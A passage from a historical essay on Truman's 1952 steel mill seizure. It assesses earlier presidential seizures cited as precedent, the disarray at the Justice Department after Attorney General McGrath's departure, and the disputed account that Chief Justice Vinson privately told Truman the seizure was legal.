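| Roosevelt, December 1941 to June 1943 | 6 | No statute, but a declared war |
| Roosevelt, June to December 1941 | 3 | No statute and no declared war; at North American, government contracts |
| Truman, April 1952 | 1 | No statute, no declared war, and no contracts that the government relied on |

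Of the 23 seizures before Truman's, 14 were made under a statute or were said to be, and six more came during a declared war. The other three were evidently North American, the Federal Shipbuilding yard in August 1941 and the parts maker Air Associates in October. Roosevelt also took over the Grand River Dam project that November, presumably under one of the statutes. Frankfurter wrote that "these three isolated instances do not add up" to an established practice.

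His sorting is debatable. Setting aside the six wartime seizures makes sense only if a declaration of war changes what a president may do to a factory at home, and American troops in Korea needed ammunition just as badly without a declaration. But Perlman had told the Court that he was not relying on the powers that come with a declared war, which made it hard for him to rely on those six.

The justices found that some of the government's other examples supported its case less than it had claimed. Relying on Biddle's 1944 testimony, Perlman had said that Wilson seized the Smith & Wesson plant on his own authority. Frankfurter found that the officers who took the plant believed they were acting under a statute. Clark found in the War Department's files that the company had missed deliveries under a compulsory government order. He also found that an enameling firm in Pennsylvania had received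 such an order on 13 September 1918 and had its plant seized the same day. These cases were better precedents for using Section 18 than for seizing plants without statutory authority.

The government's lawyers also cited Roosevelt's closing of the banks in March 1933 as something he had done without authority from a statute. Jackson replied that Roosevelt's proclamation had relied "expressly and solely" on an act of 1917.

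Lincoln's takeover of the rail and telegraph lines is a better precedent for Truman. No statute authorized it in April 1861. Congress passed a bill confirming the power the following January, and the bill's Senate sponsor said it gave the government no power it did not already have. But Lincoln was moving troops to defend the capital in a civil war, and Congress later backed him.

Attorney General Philander Knox faced almost exactly Truman's question in 1902, when Theodore Roosevelt considered seizing the Pennsylvania coal mines during a strike. Knox advised Roosevelt that he had no power to do it, and the strike ended before Roosevelt had to choose. The government's lawyers told the Court about Knox's unpublished opinion, but said that it rested largely on the view that a coal strike in one state was a local matter. Of the opinions they cited, it is the only one in which an attorney general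 told a president he could not seize an industry.

### What the courts had actually decided

The steel companies' *Brief for Plaintiff Companies* described this history in a heading as "Isolated Instances of Past Executive Action Which Were Never Legally Challenged." That is slightly overstated, because some owners did sue. But a president can do something many times without a court ruling on whether he may. An owner who welcomes the seizure, as North American's more or less did, has no reason to go to court, and others sue only for money. Jackson thought presidents had also been careful not to push claims of inherent power far enough to provoke a court test.

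Perlman conceded in the *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that none of the cases he cited contained a general declaration of presidential power, but he said they supported Truman "indirectly or by necessary inference."

The government's oldest Supreme Court case on emergency seizures came from the Mexican War. Lieutenant Colonel Mitchell had forced a trader named Harmony to bring his wagons on the Army's march to Chihuahua, where the enemy captured them. In 1852 the Court said that an officer may take private property when the danger is immediate and waiting would be too late. The government relied on that reasoning, although the Court upheld a $90,000 verdict against Mitchell because the jury had found no such emergency.

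*United States v. Russell* (1871) gave the government more support. Army quartermasters had taken three Mississippi steamboats during the Civil War, and the Court said the emergency had justified the seizure. But the owner was asking for payment rather than the return of his boats, and soldiers supplying an army in the field differ greatly from a Secretary of Commerce settling a wage dispute.

The most recent precedent was *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), which grew out of Roosevelt's seizure of the coal mines in May 1943, a few weeks before the War Labor Disputes Act became law. The Court held that the government had to compensate a mine owner for its losses. In 1952 the government's lawyers argued that the justices must therefore have accepted that the seizure was lawful, but the lawyers acknowledged that neither side had disputed its legality.

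The dispute over the retailer Montgomery Ward came closest to testing whether a president could seize property without a statute authorizing it. In 1944 Biddle told Roosevelt that he could seize the company's property under the War Labor Disputes Act, and that he could do so even without the act. A trial judge ruled against the government. An appeals court reversed that ruling but relied only on the statute, and the Supreme Court then dismissed the case as moot. Neither higher court endorsed Biddle's view that the president could act without the statute, which was the part of his advice that Truman needed.

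### The case for relying on the record anyway

A careful lawyer could still have thought in April 1952 that history supported Truman. The best authority was *United States v. Midwest Oil Co.* (1915). President Taft, who later took a narrow view of presidential power, had closed public land to oil prospectors without a statute. The Supreme Court upheld him because presidents had long taken similar actions and Congress had acquiesced. The case established that practice could count as law. Even Frankfurter accepted that principle, and objected only that three seizures in 1941 were too few to establish such a practice.

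Congress had also seemed to accept seizures. In 1943 Tom Connally, the Senate sponsor of the War Labor Disputes Act, said Roosevelt had been using "the general power of the President as Commander in Chief." When another senator proposed to ratify the coal seizure formally, Connally and Alben Barkley, the majority leader, helped defeat the proposal because it might cast doubt on a power the president already had. Over a decade, Attorneys General Murphy, Jackson, Biddle and Clark had each taken a similar view. Murphy wrote in 1939 that the president's constitutional powers had never been "specifically defined, and in fact cannot be."

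Given this history and *Pewee*, decided only a year earlier, an adviser could truthfully have told Truman that presidents had seized businesses before, that Congress had known about it, and that the Supreme Court had never ordered a president to give a factory back. Three of the nine justices in the steel case found the history convincing even after hearing the other side. But an adviser could not reasonably have told him that the courts had approved such seizures.

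The adviser should also have looked at what Congress had done since. Frankfurter counted at least 16 times after 1916 that Congress had authorized seizures by statute, always with limits. In 1947, after all the seizures on Perlman's list, the House voted down a general seizure power by more than three to one while writing Taft-Hartley.

The nearest thing to an exception came in the summer of 1941, when the House rejected a proposal to let the president seize strikebound defense plants and Roosevelt seized Federal Shipbuilding in August anyway. But some members had opposed the proposal because they thought he already had the power, so the vote did not clearly show that the House wanted to deny it to him. According to Frankfurter, the meaning of the 1947 vote was unmistakable. Supporters and opponents of Taft-Hartley both understood that a president who wanted to prevent a shutdown in a basic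 industry would have to go to Congress once mediation failed.

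## What state was the Justice Department in when advice was needed?

A lawyer who had worked through those votes in Congress could have warned Truman before he signed anything. The Justice Department was the natural place to look for one, but it lost its Attorney General, J. Howard McGrath, on 3 April, five days before the seizure. McGrath left over a corruption scandal that had been building for months and was unrelated to steel. His departure left Solicitor General Perlman running the department in the week when the White House most needed its advice.

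Disorder at the top of the Justice Department explains some of what went wrong in court, but it does not explain very well why Truman decided to seize the mills.

### A scandal over taxes

By late 1951, newspapers were full of stories about corruption in the regional tax offices. The Justice Department prosecuted tax fraud, so suspicion spread to the head of its Tax Division, T. Lamar Caudle. According to CAFE's *Blow the Lid Off the Fall of Attorney General Howard McGrath*, Caudle allegedly ignored fraud by a powerful shoe salesman in St. Louis.

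*Charles S. Murphy Oral History Interview, July 15, 1969* (Hess, 1971) contains a detailed account of Caudle's removal, which Murphy handled. A lawyer for a House committee offered to let the White House see the transcript of a closed hearing. Murphy was about to leave for Key West, Florida, where Truman took his working holidays, so Stowe read it and reported by telephone. Murphy concluded that Caudle had shown poor judgment rather than dishonesty, and that Truman should let him resign. McGrath wanted to keep him, but Truman refused. Several days later, Truman told reporters he was firing Caudle, whose letter of resignation was already in the mail.

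Time magazine reported that Truman had done this without asking McGrath's advice. According to Murphy, McGrath gave advice and Truman rejected it, which was little better for McGrath's standing.

Early in 1952 Truman told McGrath to find an outside investigator. McGrath chose Newbold Morris, a Republican reformer from New York, who started on 1 February, according to both CAFE and The Charlotte News (1952). Morris decided to begin with the Justice Department itself. He drew up a fifteen-page questionnaire about private income and planned to send it to 500 officials. H. Graham Morison, then head of the Antitrust Division, told Hess (1978), in *Oral History Interview with H. Graham Morison*, that it was "outrageous" and made everyone a suspect. McGrath evidently agreed. In March he told Truman that the questions violated personal rights, and he told Congress he might not answer them himself.

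### The week before the seizure

On Wednesday 2 April, Truman and McGrath argued at Washington's airport while they waited to greet Queen Juliana of the Netherlands. Photographers could see them but not hear them. According to CAFE, McGrath threatened to "blow the lid off" the administration if Truman did not get rid of Morris.

The next morning McGrath fired Morris. At four that afternoon Truman told startled reporters that the Attorney General had resigned. When one asked whether McGrath had gone voluntarily, Truman replied that "a resignation is always voluntary," according to the Truman Library (1952) transcript. He named James McGranery, a federal judge in Philadelphia, as the replacement. McGrath advised McGranery to bring asbestos pants. Truman had first spoken to McGranery about the job less than an hour and a half before announcing his name.

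The Charlotte News said only that Morris lost his job "earlier in the week," but the transcript's notes give the date as 3 April. The Associated Press report in The Daily Collegian, *Morris Gets Axe; McGrath Resigns; McGranery Named Attorney General* (1952), gives the same date and puts the removals of Morris and McGrath less than four hours apart.

It is harder to establish which removal Truman decided on first. CAFE says he telephoned McGrath to demand his resignation some hours after Morris's dismissal. Hess had heard that Murphy, the president's own lawyer, went to the Justice Department early that Thursday morning to ask for it, but Morison could not confirm this. Truman refused to tell reporters whether he had decided beforehand.

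The steel wage talks in New York collapsed the same day, after the union turned down an offer of 16 cents an hour. Philip Murray predicted a strike the following Wednesday, and the companies planned to start cooling their furnaces in the morning. The Daily Collegian, which carried the news on the same page as McGrath's departure, reported that only a government seizure seemed likely to avert a strike, and that people in both government and industry questioned "whether such a move would be legal." An industry spokesman promised to resist. When a reporter asked Truman that afternoon about his plans for steel, he had no comment.

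McGranery was in Washington on Friday 4 April, the day the union called its strike, and a Truman Library (1952) photograph shows him talking with Truman in the Oval Office. But he could not take over until he had finished his work as a judge and the Senate had confirmed him.

Confirming McGranery and swearing him in took more than seven weeks. Morison blamed opposition from Pennsylvania's members of Congress and said that Senator Pat McCarran had extracted promises in return for his support. Morison was not a neutral witness, because he believed that McGranery was about to fire him, and he had heard the McCarran story from a friend on the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff. McGranery took the oath on 27 May, after the justices had heard the steel case and discussed it in private, and six days before they ruled.

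McGrath's official last day was Monday 7 April, the day before the seizure. He was still formally Attorney General for most of the time the White House was settling its plans, though the president had publicly dropped him. Morison remembered Perlman moving into the office as soon as McGrath had collected his papers. Perlman may have been doing the job for five days before the seizure, although he had held the title for only one.

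### What Perlman told the White House

Stowe never said who recommended the seizure, but Murphy told Hess that he and Steelman had recommended it, and that he would do so again under the same circumstances.

By Murphy's account, Robert Lovett, the Secretary of Defense, insisted that the mills had to keep running, and the White House accepted that Truman had no choice about it. Murphy and Steelman only then asked the Justice Department for the best way to keep them running, "all the legal consequences considered." Lawyers who are asked the question in that form can rule out particular methods, but they will find it much harder to answer that the president has no lawful way to do what the Secretary of Defense has just called essential.

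Murphy dealt mainly with Perlman. He recalled the department telling the White House that it had "no reasonable doubt as to the President's authority" to take the mills. The department supported this with an older memorandum signed by Tom Clark, which Murphy called "the principal authority that we all relied on most of all." He gave no date for it. He may have meant Clark's 1949 letter to the Senate, which was about injunctions, or some longer paper behind the letter.

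Murphy's memory of the department was hazy. He inferred rather than remembered that the post of Attorney General must have been vacant, and he thought Perlman had filled it for "a good many months," when it was about seven weeks. He also had an obvious interest in sharing the blame. But he told Hess that Clark's vote against Truman surprised him more than any other setback in court, as would be expected of someone who had relied on Clark's paper.

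Perlman's confidence is hard to reconcile with the doubts in the Associated Press report, or with the memorandum of 1 April in which Kayle questioned the legal basis for seizure. Perhaps the doubters all worked outside the Justice Department, or Perlman sounded more confident to Murphy than his own staff felt. The department did not approve everything the White House proposed, if Stowe was right that it warned against using the Selective Service Act.

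We do not know what Baldridge thought before the seizure. Neither Murphy nor Kayle mentions anyone asking him, although he would have to defend the order in court the next day. The Truman Library lists an undated memorandum to him but does not name its author.

### Did anyone write an opinion or clear the order?

Murphy's answer to Hess is the best evidence that nobody wrote a formal opinion in April 1952. To explain the legal authority for his recommendation, he named a paper the department had prepared "some time in the past." If Perlman had signed a new opinion that week, Murphy would surely have mentioned it. Kayle does not mention one either, though it would have helped his defense of the White House. An opinion could still turn up in the department's files.

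The executive order is harder to trace. Under the rules of the time, a draft order normally went to the Bureau of the Budget and then to the Attorney General, whose department checked its wording and legal basis. The department's Office of Legal Counsel does that work now. Somebody presumably did it for the steel order, and with Perlman in charge, it was most likely Perlman or a lawyer under him, but that is a guess. Murphy supervised the drafting but had no independent memory of the order as a document. He could say who probably wrote the first drafts of the broadcast and the message to Congress, but he named nobody for the order.

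The drafting was rushed. Murphy said his staff wrote the broadcast in one or two days, and Truman was still changing it late on the afternoon of 8 April, finishing with perhaps twenty or thirty minutes to spare. Murphy also said that his most intense work on steel began only "at the time that it was decided to seize." Until then steel had been a labor dispute, which Steelman handled. So the president's lawyer was not fully engaged until the decision to seize had been made or was very close.

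Truman had no scheduled meeting with the Justice Department on 8 April, the day he signed the order. The Truman Library's *Daily Appointments of Harry S. Truman* (1952) lists lunch at the Supreme Court that day and, later, a private meeting with Sawyer and Steelman. McGranery had a private appointment, apparently on the 9th, and Perlman's name first appears at a Cabinet meeting that must have been on Friday 11 April. The calendar would not show telephone calls, or Murphy walking in with a message from Perlman, so Truman may well have heard the department's view on the 8th, though probably secondhand.

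Sawyer was more careful two weeks later. On 23 April he wrote to the head of the Economic Stabilization Agency about new pay terms for the steelworkers, and he made the Attorney General's approval of their legality a condition. Nobody who worked on the seizure afterward mentioned a similar written requirement for it.

### What a settled department adds

A written opinion is useful mainly because it makes objections harder to skip and requires the author to state which facts the conclusion depends on. An adviser can tell the president's counsel over the telephone that there is no reasonable doubt without explaining Congress's refusal in 1947 to grant a seizure power, but if he leaves that refusal out of a signed opinion, the next reader will notice. In April 1952 the key fact was Lovett's claim that a strike would bring disaster in Korea. Murphy admitted to Hess that the later strike produced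 no such disaster, and he thought the case for the seizure had become much weaker by the time the Court ruled.

A president also needs a senior lawyer who will tell him no. Morison told Hess about a Cabinet meeting, probably in 1951, that he attended in McGrath's place. Oscar Chapman, the Secretary of the Interior, wanted Truman to limit imports of foreign oil, and Sawyer and the military agreed. Morison told Truman that the plan would break the antitrust laws. Truman immediately sided with him, and by Morison's account the oil lobby needed seven months to change the president's mind. The story makes Morison look good, but it suggests that Truman would accept a flat legal objection from a Justice Department lawyer who was in the room. Morison was not even the department's second-ranking official, so the lack of a permanent Attorney General need not have prevented someone from objecting in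 April 1952.

Lawyers also need to agree on a theory of the case before they first face a judge. The government had less than a day to do this before the hearing of 9 April. It then had two weeks before the hearing in front of Judge Pine, and used them poorly. Howard Westwood, one of the steel companies' lawyers, reviewed Maeva Marcus's history *Truman and the Steel Seizure Case* under the same title. He says the government's brief for Pine parroted one from the Montgomery Ward dispute. That older brief argued from the war power, which was a poor fit for the undeclared war in Korea. Westwood and his colleagues guessed that the government would reuse it, and wrote their own brief with that in mind.

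### Did the turmoil cause the mistake?

The department's handling of the lawsuit is the best evidence that the turmoil did harm. Perlman was doing two jobs. When Baldridge, arguing before Pine, claimed more power for the president than the White House thought necessary, Murphy and others asked Perlman to intervene. Perlman "found various and sundry reasons" why this would be extremely difficult, and changes came too slowly for Murphy and the others. Murphy did not say what the reasons were. An Attorney General with the president's full backing might have taken Baldridge off the case or rewritten the argument overnight.

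Even so, better management might not have produced a better argument. Westwood, who had been on the other side and had no reason to protect Baldridge, thought the criticism of Baldridge unfair because the government never managed to state a less extreme position. He cited Justice Jackson's opinion as proof. Perlman had more than a month after the seizure to prepare before he argued the case in the Supreme Court, and he lost.

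The decision to seize the mills is much harder to blame on McGrath's departure. Kayle was already writing about the legal basis for a seizure on 1 April, two days before McGrath left. Truman had held a broad view of his office for decades, as Hechler showed, and four earlier attorneys general had made statements that supported it. Even a calm department might have written a new opinion that repeated those statements with better citations.

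The department was already unsettled under McGrath. Morison liked McGrath but said he lacked zeal for the work. When Morison wanted to bring an antitrust case, McGrath's usual response was "Show me where to sign." Clark had regularly brought the division heads together to discuss their problems, but McGrath did not. Morison wrote McGrath as many as five memoranda warning of trouble inside the department and saw no action on any of them.

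Morison was unreliable on details. He thought McGrath was holding out for Justice Frank Murphy's seat on the Supreme Court, which Clark had already filled by the time McGrath became Attorney General. But Morison was an affectionate friend of McGrath's and had no motive to invent his description of McGrath's habits. Morison also remembered Perlman holding the division heads' meetings as Acting Attorney General. If he meant the spring of 1952, the change in leadership may have improved coordination.

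Neither of the White House lawyers who later defended the seizure blamed the advice on the vacancy at Attorney General, though both were ready to fault Baldridge and the vacancy would have given them another excuse. Murphy barely remembered the vacancy. Kayle mentions that an Acting Attorney General was running the department, but only in a list of things that had turned the public against Truman and made the Supreme Court more likely to take the case quickly.

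At most, the turmoil probably removed a small chance that someone would stop the original decision. An Attorney General could have objected, as Philander Knox did in 1902 when he told Theodore Roosevelt that he could not seize the coal mines, but nothing about McGrath suggests that he would have. The White House could also have asked McGrath before the week of his dismissal. The steel companies rejected the Wage Stabilization Board's terms in March, while he was still in office, and neither Murphy nor Kayle recalls anyone asking him for an opinion.

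## Did Chief Justice Vinson tell Truman the seizure was legal?

Several books say that before the seizure Truman asked Chief Justice Fred Vinson whether he could lawfully take the mills, and that Vinson told him he could. If so, Vinson had advised one side before the lawsuit began. But nearly all the evidence traces back to Treasury Secretary John Snyder, who apparently told the story to a journalist decades later.

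### Where the story came from

The journalist Robert Donovan wrote about the steel dispute in *Tumultuous Years*, his 1982 history of Truman's second term. According to Donovan, Vinson "privately advised the president to go ahead with the seizure" on legal grounds, which was a very questionable thing for a chief justice to do. In Donovan's account, Snyder argued hard against taking the mills, and Truman answered that the Chief Justice himself had assured him a seizure would be legal and constitutional.

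St. Clair and Gugin (2002), in *Chief Justice Fred M. Vinson of Kentucky*, followed the story from there. Reporters asked Donovan whether Snyder was his source, and he would not confirm it. After Snyder died, according to the historian Robert Ferrell, Donovan acknowledged that it was. Ferrell reported this in his biography *Harry S. Truman: A Life*. (St. Clair and Gugin say that Ferrell's book came out four years after Donovan's, but their own bibliography dates it to 1994, which makes it twelve.)

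The assurance therefore passed from Vinson to Truman to Snyder to Donovan. St. Clair and Gugin went through about four hundred boxes of Vinson's papers and wrote that no direct evidence supports this account.

Margaret Truman, the president's daughter, made a similar claim in *Bess W. Truman*, her 1986 book about her mother. She wrote that her father talked with Vinson before the seizure, and that Vinson assured him it was legal and the Supreme Court would uphold it.

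Margaret Truman may have known more than she wrote, but there is no good reason to count her as an independent witness. Her book appeared four years after Donovan's, and The New York Times had covered his claim in August 1982, so she could easily have taken the story from him. Her account would be valuable if it came from her parents or their letters, and she had access to both. St. Clair and Gugin cite her book for a 1950 letter in which Truman reminded his wife how loyal Vinson had been to him. But if she had also printed a letter about steel, they would probably not have called her claim second-hand.

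Donovan stated as fact that Vinson had given the advice. Later writers repeated the claim with the same certainty and often left out Snyder, so their readers could not tell how little evidence there was. Korman's primer does this, as does Rosen's *A Question of Temperament* (2006), the introduction to a popular book about the Supreme Court. Rosen adds that the advice emboldened Truman to act.

| Account | What Vinson told Truman, according to the account |
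|---|---|
| Donovan, 1982 | The president could legally seize the steel industry, and doing so would be constitutional. |
| Margaret Truman, 1986 | The seizure was legal, and the Supreme Court would uphold it. |
| Rosen, 2006 | The seizure would be legal under the president's executive powers, and a majority of the Court would support it. |
| Korman, undated | The seizure would probably survive in court. |

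In the passages that St. Clair and Gugin quote, Donovan reported only an opinion about the law. Later writers added the prediction about how the Court would vote. The difference matters because a judge can believe that a seizure is constitutional and still expect his colleagues to disagree.

Stories about Truman and Vinson tend to change as people repeat them. Clark Clifford, who was Truman's counsel before Charles Murphy, remembered a game of high-low poker at one of Vinson's birthday parties, with about $3,000 in the pot. Vinson needed a jack or lower, Truman dealt him a queen, and Vinson called the president a son of a bitch. James Paul, one of Vinson's law clerks, told the same story at a 2007 reunion of clerks, for which he had prepared by reading David McCullough's biography of Truman. *Supreme Court Law Clerks' Recollections of October Term 1951* (Hileman, Mikva and colleagues, 2008)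 records what the clerks said there. In Paul's version the game was blackjack, though nobody had any reason to change that detail.

### How close were Truman and Vinson?

Truman and Vinson were close enough for the story to be plausible. They became close friends soon after Truman took office as president in 1945. While Vinson was at the Treasury, Truman wanted him in almost every conference, and in 1946 Truman appointed him Chief Justice. The friendship was publicly known, and in June 1952 Time called Vinson the president's "close friend and confidant," but few people knew how much he was still advising Truman.

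Some of their time together was social. Justice Tom Clark recalled leaving the Court with Vinson after the justices' Saturday conference, flying to Norfolk and joining Truman on the presidential yacht, where they played poker until late on Sunday. The yacht's commander said some guests played with a limit on their losses, but Vinson belonged to the "expensive group." Truman's wife and daughter called Vinson "Poppa Vin."

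Vinson also helped Truman with politics. In 1948 he sat in on discussions about whom Truman should choose as his running mate. The two men reportedly talked late at night, after the president's last visitor had left.

That October Truman asked Vinson to go to Moscow and meet Joseph Stalin, partly hoping it would help his election campaign. Vinson did not want to go. He told Truman that justices should stick to their work on the Court, and that he would have to resign if he went. But he said that if Truman made it a presidential request, "I shall have a clear duty to comply." Truman made the request, and Vinson agreed. The trip fell through only because George Marshall, the Secretary of State, objected.

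Truman wanted Vinson to succeed him as president. By his own account, he raised the idea with Vinson in the summer of 1950 and again in October and November 1951, the last time while the Vinsons were spending Thanksgiving with his family in Florida. Charles Murphy grew impatient for an answer and went to Vinson's apartment. Vinson asked whether the president had sent him, and Murphy said no. "Well, I'm not going to tell you," Vinson replied. "I'll tell him." Vinson turned Truman down in December or January, a few months before the seizure.

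Murphy's visit is useful evidence because he later took a leading part in the steel decision. If Vinson would not discuss the presidency with Murphy, he was unlikely to let him learn of an improper conversation on steel. The White House staff's silence about such a conversation is therefore weak evidence of whether it took place.

Vinson did have scruples about leaving the Court for another public job. In December 1950, when newspapers were suggesting him for Secretary of State, he assured his fellow justices that nobody had asked him and that he did not want the job. He also told Truman that he did not think he should use the Court as a stepping stone to the presidency. But he does not seem to have objected to giving Truman private advice, even on a matter as partisan as the choice of a running mate.

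If Truman did ask Vinson about the mills, he could have guessed the answer. During the Second World War Vinson had run the government's program to hold down wages and prices, and had been ready to seize the railroads and the mines. Wilbur Lester, who worked for him during the Montgomery Ward dispute, said Vinson never doubted that a president had to act in an emergency to preserve the country. While the justices were considering the United Mine Workers case in 1947, Vinson reportedly told Justice Frank Murphy, "We've got to help the administration out of this mess."

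All this makes it easy to imagine Vinson encouraging Truman. But anyone who knew Vinson could have predicted his view of a seizure, so the story would also have been easy to invent or exaggerate.

### Is Snyder a believable witness?

Snyder was certainly in a position to hear this from Truman. They had been friends since they served in the Army Reserve after the First World War. In *John W. Snyder Oral History Interview, January 8, 1969*, Snyder told Hess (1970) that he had a direct telephone line to the White House, that most of his talks with Truman took place after hours in the residential part of the building, and that few of his appointments went through the office records. The lack of a suitable meeting on Truman's calendar is therefore not evidence against Snyder's account.

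However, Snyder and Vinson disliked each other. According to St. Clair and Gugin, Vinson had worked hard to keep Snyder out of jobs in the administration and was sorry when Snyder replaced him at the Treasury. Snyder thought Vinson a good negotiator but a weak administrator who was "always trying to step forward politically."

Snyder's story suited him. It blamed Vinson for one of Truman's worst defeats, gave Truman, whom Snyder admired, an excuse for the mistake, and made Snyder the adviser who had been right. This doesn't show that he made it up, but a historian would want support from someone with less at stake.

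Truman's own writings do not confirm the story. He described the steel dispute in detail in his memoirs, published in 1955 and 1956, but St. Clair and Gugin point out that he never listed Snyder among the people he consulted about seizing plants. This is only weak evidence against the story. Snyder might have objected without being asked, and Truman had an obvious reason to leave out a conversation that would embarrass Vinson, who had died in 1953.

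Snyder had a good opportunity to tell the story himself. The January 1969 interview was his twenty-fourth with Hess, and he criticized former colleagues freely. He said that Clifford had maneuvered to get his own ideas into the president's policy, and he mocked how "omnipotent" Clifford appeared in his own papers. In the Truman Library's index to Snyder's interviews, which run to more than 1,900 pages, the entries for Vinson concern his move to the Treasury, his part in planning the postwar economy, and the proposed trip to Moscow.

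An index can miss a passing remark, but St. Clair and Gugin also used these interviews, and took Snyder's complaint about Vinson's ambition from one of them. For the steel story they cited only Donovan, Ferrell and Margaret Truman, though Snyder's own words would have been much better evidence. Most likely Snyder never told Hess the story.

An innocent explanation for his silence is that Truman was still alive during the interviews and Snyder knew that researchers would read the transcripts. He might have felt freer to speak after Truman died in 1972, especially to a writer who would not name him. But waiting made his memory less reliable. He warned Hess in 1969 that "the memory does shorten as time goes on," and Donovan's book came out thirteen years later.

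Ferrell, who identified Snyder as the source, was skeptical. He argued that Truman, who had studied law for two years in Kansas City, knew he could not properly get information about the steel case from the Chief Justice. This objection is weak because Truman had repeatedly urged a sitting Chief Justice to run for president and had asked him to go on a diplomatic mission in the middle of an election campaign. Truman may have known the rule and ignored it, or he may have thought it did not apply until somebody sued.

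A better reason for doubt is that Truman did not need Vinson's approval. If Truman was as sure of his powers as Hechler describes, he had less reason to seek reassurance, though he might still have mentioned his plans to Vinson, his friend, over cards.

Another possibility is that Truman exaggerated. If Snyder was pressing him hard, Truman could have tried to end the argument by saying that the Chief Justice thought the seizure was legal. He might have based this on a general remark by Vinson about emergency powers, or on what he knew of Vinson's views on seizures during the war. Snyder would then have reported Truman's words accurately, even though Vinson had never given an opinion on the steel mills.

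### What did Vinson's clerks know?

Newton Minow and Howard Trienens, two of Vinson's law clerks, suspected that he had told Truman the seizure would be legal. They told St. Clair and Gugin in 1994 that the Court's steel ruling was the only thing that ever visibly upset Vinson, normally a mild man. Time supports their account of his mood, reporting that he took an hour to read his dissent aloud and often raised his voice with emotion.

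But Vinson had other reasons to be upset. He had just lost a very important case for a close friend, and Clark, whose support he had hoped for, had voted the other way. Minow and Trienens knew Vinson well enough to notice something unusual, but they were guessing at the cause. Paul said Vinson was rather formal with his clerks, so he probably didn't confide in them.

At the 2007 reunion, law professor Ken Gormley told the clerks that some recent biographies said Truman had consulted Vinson about the seizure, and had perhaps communicated with Justice Sherman Minton as well. He asked whether anyone wanted to comment. Abner Mikva, who had been Minton's clerk, answered with a different story.

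Mikva had the impression that Minton had played poker with Truman and Vinson at the White House some nights before the Court announced its decision. Minton told his clerks afterward that all three men were upset with Justice Harold Burton. They thought Burton did not understand how important the case was to the president, and that Clark would have supported Truman if Burton had. Mikva was not sure whether the game took place before the justices heard the case, or even before the seizure.

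The conversation cannot have taken place before the seizure, because Burton had no case to take a position on then. The justices did not vote until 16 May. If Mikva's memory is right, two justices probably sat with the president in the second half of May and complained about a colleague's vote before the Court had announced its decision. That would be worse than anything in Snyder's story, because the president was in effect one of the parties.

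Mikva's account is hard to believe in full. According to St. Clair and Gugin, Truman was surprised when he lost, and he should not have been if Vinson and Minton had already told him how Burton and Clark were voting. Mikva was speaking fifty-five years later and may have remembered complaints from June as having been made in May. Paul recalled Truman telling Vinson that putting Clark on the Court was the worst mistake he ever made, which sounds like the same anger, expressed after the ruling.

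Vinson tried to keep the result secret. On 16 May he sent the other justices a memorandum asking them to prevent leaks, according to The Jackson List's *Supreme Court Non-Leaking Law Clerks (1952)* (2023). The clerks also knew to keep it secret. Mikva and his fellow clerk knew Truman would lose and had heard that the union and the companies were close to a settlement. They considered calling Arthur Goldberg, the union's lawyer, to tell him to settle quickly, but decided not to.

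### The lunch and the message

According to Korman, Minton invited Truman to the Supreme Court lunch on the president's calendar for 8 April. If Truman went, he was with at least one justice hours before he seized the mills and would have had a chance to speak to Vinson.

The lunch is still weak evidence for Snyder's story. Korman says only that it was scheduled, not that it took place. Murphy's staff was already writing the broadcast by then, so the decision came before the lunch. It would also have been awkward for Truman to ask the Chief Justice for a private legal opinion in front of other justices, and he had much better opportunities at night and on weekends.

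The evidence for a contact on 3 May is much stronger, because Burton wrote about it in his diary. The justices met that day to decide whether to take the steel case. During the discussion, Vinson received word that Truman had said he would order wage increases unless the dispute was settled by Monday. Vinson did not tell the others until they had voted to take the case.

St. Clair and Gugin do not say who sent the message. It could have come from the White House, the government's lawyers, or someone who had heard the news. Truman was using the threat of a raise to press the companies that day, so he had no reason to hide it from them. Vinson probably delayed because he saw that his colleagues should not vote on whether to hear the case with the president's deadline in front of them, or at least that it would look bad if they did.

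The message may even have hurt Truman. If Vinson passed on the news before the justices settled the terms of that day's order, he gave them a good reason to forbid the raise and thereby end the settlement talks. In any case, the message was about Truman's plans and is not evidence of what Vinson had told him a month earlier.

### Would the advice have broken any rules?

In August 1982, The New York Times asked Bruce Murphy about the reported advice. He had written a book about the secret political activities of Justices Louis Brandeis and Felix Frankfurter. He said people could call Vinson's conduct inappropriate or unwise but not unethical, "because there's no ethical standard governing that sort of behavior."

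Murphy found that two-thirds of the justices in the Court's history had done political work off the bench, such as advising presidents, suggesting laws or recommending people for jobs. Frankfurter did a good deal of it while publicly saying that judges should not.

Murphy was right that Vinson faced no rule anyone was likely to enforce, but he went too far in saying there was no standard. In 1793 the justices refused to answer a list of legal questions from George Washington, and the Court had declined to give presidents formal legal advice since then. Under the American Bar Association's 1924 canons, a judge was not to allow private communications meant to influence his decisions when the other side could not reply. The canons were only guidance, though, and before 8 April Vinson could have said there was no case to decide.

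A 1948 federal law did require a justice to withdraw from a case if he had acted as a lawyer in it, or if he was so closely connected to a party that taking part would be improper. But the law left it to the justice to decide whether a connection made taking part improper, so Vinson could judge for himself whether his friendship with Truman, or anything he had told Truman, was a reason to withdraw.

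If Vinson had told Truman that the seizure was legal, hearing the case would have been a more serious fault than giving the advice. All nine justices took their seats on 12 May, so the steel companies would have been arguing before a judge who had privately committed himself to the other side. They could not have asked him to withdraw over a conversation they knew nothing about.

Clifford, who was part of the same circle, saw nothing wrong at the time with Vinson's presence at the 1948 meeting about a running mate, since it had no bearing on any matter before the Court. Advice about the steel mills would violate the spirit of even that lenient standard, because Truman's advisers expected the companies to sue. Clifford later decided that justices should not be presidential confidants at all. He wrote that such talks tie a justice to the president's political fortunes, "at least subconsciously,"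 and could affect the justice's opinion on many issues.

The written rules are stricter now. Since 1974 a justice has had to withdraw from any case in which people might reasonably question his or her impartiality. In November 2023 the Court adopted a code of conduct under which justices should avoid private communications about a pending or impending matter. "Impending" would seem to cover a seizure that everyone expects to end in a lawsuit. But the code did not provide for outside enforcement, and each justice still decides whether to withdraw.

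Justices' habits have also changed. Soon after the 1952 ruling, Justice Hugo Black invited Truman and the other justices to a party at his house. Truman told Black that he did not much like his law but the bourbon was good. Rosen calls this kind of socializing "no longer thinkable" since Watergate. He also notes that Chief Justice John Roberts withdrew in 2006 from a case about President George W. Bush's military commissions because he had ruled on it as an appeals court judge. Roberts had formed his view in open court after hearing both sides, whereas Vinson, if Snyder was right, had formed his in private after hearing only Truman.

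### How likely is it, and what was it worth?

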